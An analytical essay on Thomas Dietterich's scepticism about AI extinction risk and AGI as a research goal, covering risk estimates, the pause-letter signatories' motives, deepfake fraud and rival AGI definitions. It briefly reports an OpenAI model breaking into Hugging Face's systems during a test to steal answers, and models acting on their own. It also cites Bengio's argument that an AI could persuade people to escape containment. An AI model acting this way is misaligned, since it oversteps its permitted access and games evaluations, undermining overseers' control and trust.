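The middle term is the chance that at least one of the two bad things happens, assuming they are independent. Someone who puts *P*(A) at 30%, *P*(B) and *P*(C) at 50% each, and the chance that the defences work at 98% gets a risk of about 0.45%. Raising *P*(A) to 80% and lowering the chance that the defences work to 50% gives a risk of 30%. Neither set of inputs is unreasonable. Bengio suggested averaging many experts' answers, but the result would still be a guess. The formula also covers catastrophes well short of extinction.

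The exercise does show where people disagree, in this case mostly about defence, which they can study. Bengio's FAQ distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain" for this reason. If a scenario is broadly plausible and the details are unclear, he thinks the sensible response is to work on the details. Dietterich said much the same in 2015, when he and Horvitz asked computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control.

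A subtler version of Dietterich's worry comes from Ben Garfinkel, who posted as bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on existential risk. He observed that the community tends to worry more about risks that are harder to analyse. When people first hear of a poorly understood danger, they can reasonably give it something like a 10% chance of being existential. But if 10% is an honest first guess, closer study should usually lower it. A list of the most worrying risks may therefore be partly a list of the least understood ones, which is a good reason to distrust the estimates but not to stop studying the risks.

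Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, puts the complaint about vagueness in engineering terms. Risk is the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it, and how vulnerable that value is. With human extinction, the exposure is enormous because it includes everyone who would otherwise have lived. But the hazard is specified only as "AI", a word Benthall thinks is too politically loaded to be precise. Benthall is right that the hazard needs to be broken into more specific parts, and the first of Bengio's questions, about cost and capability within ten years, is at least a start.

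### Who gained from the statements

Later in the discussion, Dietterich turned to the motives behind both statements. He said the organisations that issued them get most of their money from donors worried about existential threats, and he called the statements "exactly like fundraising letters that I get from politicians". He named the Future of Life Institute as a group with a clear interest in raising money this way.

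Dietterich was more careful about companies such as OpenAI. He did not know the people and said their motives were hard to judge. He attributed to "many critics" the claim that the companies wanted regulation to keep competitors out, but added himself that they had an incentive to do so. He put Hinton, Bengio and many others in a third group, whose concern he considered genuine, and felt that the first two groups might be exploiting them.

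The suspicion about companies had a basis. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked Congress for an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability (Brookings, *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*). Companies that already have lawyers can get a licence more easily. Four days after the AIhub discussion, Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power and probably backfire. Bengio also warned against policies that would strengthen a few companies.

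But the charge fits the licensing proposal better than it fits either statement. The extinction statement included no call for barriers, and the pause would have held back OpenAI, which had made GPT-4 and was presumably working on its successor. Sanmay Das, another of the AIhub participants, thought some people might be keeping existential risk in the news to avoid regulation. Different people may have wanted different things, but a theory of motives that can explain both a wish for regulation and a wish to avoid it needs more evidence than anyone in the discussion offered.

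*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), written for a course at MIT, offers some evidence of the motives of the pause letter's signatories, as opposed to its organisers. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, got 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost nobody had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Others wanted to prompt regulators to act, or to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down.

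This half supports Dietterich. The institute benefited from the names of famous people who did not share its main fear, and newspapers could easily assume that all thousand signatories expected doom. But "exploited" is too strong. These senior people knew what they disagreed with, signed anyway, and used the institute's publicity for their own purposes, many of which were close to Dietterich's. His three groups leave out signatories who care most about misinformation and fraud and think an alarming letter is the quickest way to get politicians to listen.

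The sample is small and consists of people willing to answer students' emails. It also provides no evidence about the company heads who signed the extinction statement two months later.

Even if Dietterich was right about every motive, it would not follow that the risk is small. A charity that raises money for flood defences gains from frightening people about floods, but this doesn't change how likely a flood is. Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something, so Dietterich's second complaint strengthens his third. If outsiders can't assess the risk, they are relying on testimony and should ask about the motives of everyone who gives it. Hauert expressed concern that people would not want to enter a field with a reputation for threatening humanity, so AI professors had an interest too. The Future of Life Institute had also recommended a grant for Dietterich's own work,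 so its donors' fear of extinction was helping the sort of research he thought more urgent.

The same dispute resumed in September 2026. Benthall noted that the latest warnings arrived just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic to give his warning, and he accused both it and his former employer OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, as Franzen reports. That is hard to read as marketing. Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe, said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). People who change their minds to their own disadvantage are more credible than people who repeat what their donors believe, though they can still be wrong.

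### Deepfakes, fraud and cyberattacks

Dietterich wanted people to think about deception instead. Once a machine can pass the Turing test, by passing for a person in conversation, criminals can use it to impersonate people. He told the AIhub group he was "stunned" that this hadn't occurred to him until it happened, though he had partly anticipated it in 2014, when he worried about malware that imitates a bank's customers.

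Dietterich considered social engineering, or tricking people instead of breaking into machines, the hardest kind of attack to defend against. He thought engineers could keep hardening the interfaces between programs, though that would be a constant struggle, but he saw no similar way to harden a person. He knew someone who had been through a fake kidnapping. Callers claimed to have her daughter and let her speak to what sounded like the girl, but the voice was synthetic, and it took about an hour to find that out.

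One case shows that the crime is possible but not how common it is. People on the other side of the argument feared it too. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that voice cloning would make false kidnapping claims far more effective. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails. In his FAQ, Bengio asks governments to ban counterfeiting human identities as severely as counterfeiting money, to have machine-made content identified as such, and to make people register in person for some internet accounts. Criminals would ignore the ban, but registration might make them easier to find.

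Dietterich's fear for the human mind is also hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2015, when he dismissed as science fiction the idea of a devious machine persuading people to give it more resources. If a synthetic voice can hold a frightened mother's attention for an hour, people are easier to manipulate than he assumed then. A machine acting for itself would be different from the human criminals he had in mind in 2023, but it would exploit the same weakness. Bengio relies on that weakness when he argues that cutting a dangerous AI off from the internet might not contain it, because somebody still has to talk to it, and that an AI could pay or persuade people to do what it cannot do itself.

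Dietterich's forecast about cyberattacks has held up well. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, recalls that in 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely working for the Chinese state, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. In September 2026 the company said it had also blocked attempts to use its models for surveillance and for research that could have led to biological weapons. In October 2026 even the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, headlined its *AI Safety Newsletter* with fears of a "hackpocalypse".

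His claim that the new threats are "more cybersecurity" than existential has not held up as well, because some incidents are now both. Veiga reports that in July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had acted on their own. According to Fortune (2026), an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test to steal the answers, without any criminal asking it to. The damage was small, and Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own test. Hugging Face's security staff were dealing with an ordinary break-in, but for OpenAI it was also a minor loss of control.

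Security experts interviewed that September thought the incidents on record justified tighter oversight but not panic, according to Hall (2026) in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Dietterich might have drawn the same conclusion. Bengio also asks for more oversight in his FAQ, so the two camps are closer on the next practical step than their language suggests. They disagree about what to do if oversight fails. After a fraud, a bank can refund the customer and change its procedures, which nobody could do after an extinction.

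## The April 2024 thread against AGI as a goal

In a six-post thread on 17 April 2024, Dietterich turned from the dangers of AI to its purpose. He first argued that AGI, by which he meant a system that matches or exceeds people across all tasks, has the same defects as the Turing test because it defines intelligence by human performance. He asked whether people need machines to do what people already do well.

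Dietterich's opening post supports the claim that AGI is an undesirable goal, but not two others that critics of AGI often combine with it: that the term is ill-defined and that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. He defines AGI fairly clearly and makes no forecast. His objection would be more urgent if AGI were easy to reach.

### The Turing test and its defects

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" as a practical substitute for asking whether machines can think. He started from a party game in which a judge talks to an unseen man and woman, who each try to convince the judge that they are the woman. Turing suggested putting a machine in the man's place. Most people now know a simpler version, in which the judge has to tell a machine from a person.

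Dietterich's objection has a long history in the field. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that passing the test was not a sensible goal and that pursuing it was damaging AI. Some of their complaints were about the test as an experiment, such as that the result depends on how clever the judge is. A machine that seems human 90% of the time will almost always fail, so the test can't measure partial progress. A machine also has to hide whatever it does better than a person, and Hayes and Ford thought the test called for "an artificial con artist". The winner of one competition sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced at human typing speed.

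Hayes and Ford's larger complaint was about the aim of imitating humans. "There is no shortage of humans," they wrote, and people already know how to make more. They compared AI to flight. For centuries inventors copied birds, with flapping wings and sometimes a beak, which was reasonable when nobody knew how birds flew. Progress came when people like the Wright brothers stopped imitating birds and solved lift, control and power-to-weight ratio one at a time. Nobody thinks aviation has failed because an aeroplane that can fly at three times the speed of sound can't land on a branch. Yet critics called the expert systems of the 1980s "brittle" because they worked only in their own field, which Hayes and Ford pointed out is true of most machines.

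Only some of these complaints apply to AGI. The complaint about deception doesn't, because a system that "matches or exceeds" people can be far better than any person at arithmetic. The complaint about partial progress does, since a system that beat people at every task but one would still not be AGI in Dietterich's wording. The complaint about the aim applies in full and is very close to Dietterich's own question.

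The argument that there is no shortage of humans is also weaker than it sounds, because there is a shortage of nurses, and of experts who will answer questions at any hour for almost nothing. A machine that only equalled people would still be enormously useful, because its owner could copy it. The better argument against this goal concerns who gains, since a machine that does exactly what a worker does can most easily replace that worker, while one that does what nobody can do gives people something new. Brynjolfsson writes in *The Turing Trap* that equalling people has nonetheless been the implicit or explicit goal of thousands of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs since Turing.

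Researchers have found it hard to stop using human ability as the standard for AGI. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a computer or a skilled professional spends several days on work tasks designed by a judge. The test shifts attention from small talk to useful work, but its standard is still what a person can do at a desk.

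### What Dietterich would build instead

Dietterich had described an alternative in a thread on 31 December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT. He listed things an AI system needs, including models of the world, itself and people. A world model lets a system predict what would happen if it took a given action. Its model of itself should include its own limits, an idea he had been promoting since at least 2015. Modeling people lets it take account of what they know and want.

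Dietterich (2024) developed his criticism of language models in a talk, *What's Wrong with Large Language Models*. He called them "our first case of creating a broadly-knowledgeable AI system" and credited them with learning new tasks from a few examples. But according to Oregon State University's *What's wrong with LLMs and what we should be building instead*, they are expensive to train and update, have little knowledge of anything outside language, and produce false and self-contradictory statements. Dietterich thought companies were spending a lot of money working around these flaws, and he wanted a new kind of large model without them.

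The same slides include the line "AI is far from being solved". This claim about timing, which the opening of the April thread does not make, has held up less well than the rest. By late 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Dietterich's alternative is a system with good models of the world, itself and other people. Such a system could probably do a very wide range of human work, so researchers might arrive at AGI, by his own definition, without aiming for it. A system that knows its limits can stop and ask for help, but self-knowledge might also help it recognise when somebody is testing it. Understanding what people want is as useful for manipulating them as for helping them. His proposal gives researchers a better reason to build a general system, but it doesn't obviously make the system safer.

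### Whether anyone can define AGI

A few weeks before the thread, Mitchell (2024) wrote in the *Science* article *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that the AI community was hotly debating whether AGI "means anything coherent at all", while governments and the largest technology companies were making important decisions based on what they expected from it.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must be able to do physical tasks. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Earlier definitions included physical tasks, but according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, people dropped these when it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with laundry and doorknobs. A system that could do all office work but could not fold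 a shirt would therefore be AGI under some definitions, but not under Dietterich's wording, which specifies "all tasks".

His wording is also stricter than any standard people apply to each other. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current AI already has general intelligence, meaning strong performance across many areas. According to Johnson, Chen told the University of California that people wrongly expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, which "no individual human can do". *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the four treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. The difference matters because someone can be generally intelligent and bad at most jobs.

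Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues think the confusion does real damage. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus.** People use one word for different goals and believe they agree.
- **Supercharging bad science.** When the goal is vague, almost any result can count as progress towards it.
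- **Presuming value-neutrality.** Researchers treat the choice of which abilities count as a technical matter, though it depends on what people value.
- **Goal lottery.** Money, luck or fashion picks the goal. One example is the race for top scores on benchmarks that predict real performance poorly.
- **Generality debt.** Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
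- **Normalized exclusion.** Other disciplines and communities get too little say in what AI is for.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead of AGI. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That aim is worthier than AGI but even vaguer, and everybody could agree to it while meaning different things, which is the first trap described in their own paper. They also accept that their points apply well beyond AGI, so dropping the word would not remove the problems. Their most useful advice is to be specific, as the Wright brothers were.

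Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed another definition in October 2025. *A Definition of AGI* counts a system as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of an educated adult. They divide cognition into many areas, choose tests for each and combine the scores, and a system that gets 100% is AGI. Hendrycks runs the organisation behind the extinction statement, and his 32 co-authors include Bengio as well as Tegmark and Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute. Their use of a human standard to measure progress towards AGI doesn't mean they want it to be built.

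On the day the definition came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another co-author, endorsed it as a good starting point in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* But he also used the piece to promote his *New York Times* essay, which argues that AGI is not the right near-term goal. He wants companies to build specialised tools for science, medicine and education. He thinks economic definitions of AGI are misguided, because the iPhone has earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars without being AGI. He also acknowledges weaknesses in the new definition, including that developers can game benchmarks and that the weights given to the tests are fairly arbitrary.

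A single score also hides how a system's abilities vary between areas. If two areas count equally, a system that scores 100% in one and 20% in the other gets 60% overall, the same as a system that scores 60% in both. The two systems would be useful for different things and dangerous in different ways. A scale that stops at the level of a well-educated adult also doesn't measure how far a system exceeds that level.

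Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer the complaint that AGI is ill-defined, but they don't answer Dietterich's objection and didn't set out to. However precisely they measure the gap between AI and human performance, he can still ask why anyone should want to close it.

### AAAI's 2025 report

Dietterich was on the panel for AAAI's report on the future of AI research, which Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, organised and published in March 2025. Bengio contributed to its chapter on AGI. The panel worked on 17 topics in separate groups, so Dietterich's membership does not show that he agreed with every chapter. According to Smith's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026), he joined the panel on how perceptions of AI compare with reality for a later series of video discussions. Horvitz and Russell were on the AGI panel.

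The AAAI report found that the field had no formal definition of AGI and no agreed tests for it, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Its survey covered 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Dietterich's doubts about the goal were therefore fairly mainstream among the mostly academic respondents, but 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms exist.

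The figure that got the most attention was that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the advances of 2026. They were also judging only one method, so their answers provide little evidence about whether AGI is a good idea.

### Danger without AGI

In response to arguments about AGI, though not to Dietterich specifically, people who worry about catastrophe say that a system can be dangerous long before it matches people at everything. It only needs enough ability in the areas that matter, such as finding flaws in software, planning, or persuading people to help. If people can do everything that some catastrophe requires, AI will have the necessary abilities by the time it reaches AGI, and perhaps years earlier.

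Demski (2024), in *Modern Transformers are AGI, and Human-Level*, complained that people worried about existential risk often ask how long until AGI when they mean how long until doom or the point of no return. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in its work on AGI broadly agreed that the risks grow as systems reason better, act more autonomously and contribute more to research and planning, and do not depend on a single milestone. Some sceptics also reject the milestone. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for safety. Both sides can be right about the milestone and still disagree completely about how dangerous the systems are.

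Current abilities are certainly uneven. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Google researchers wrote questions that people find easy and at least one model had got wrong. Four people tried each original question with nothing but pen and paper, and the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four had solved. On those, individual answers were right 90.8% of the time, and the median person took about a minute. (That flatters people a little, since the same answers decided which questions stayed. Before the selection, the figure was 80.3%.)

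The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, which is better than the people did. But when the researchers required a model to be right every time, on repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. So AI systems that can settle old mathematical conjectures still misread pictures that a person would understand in a minute. They are not AGI by Dietterich's definition, but knowing that gives a user very little idea of what they can do. This is good evidence for his complaint about using humans as the yardstick, and it equally supports worrying about AI before it reaches AGI.

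A missing ability can still be a safeguard. A system that cannot handle laboratory equipment needs a person to do it, and an unreliable system may fail halfway through a long plan. But a missing ability only prevents harm if the harmful task requires it, and nobody chose which abilities these systems would lack.

Dietterich had accepted the premise of this reply in 2015, when he and Horvitz warned about autonomous systems with access to weapons. If companies took his advice and stopped pursuing AGI, they would probably build fewer broad, autonomous systems, which Bengio would welcome. But narrow tools also have risks. AAAI's report cites researchers who reversed the sign of the objective in a system meant to avoid toxic molecules and got highly toxic ones.
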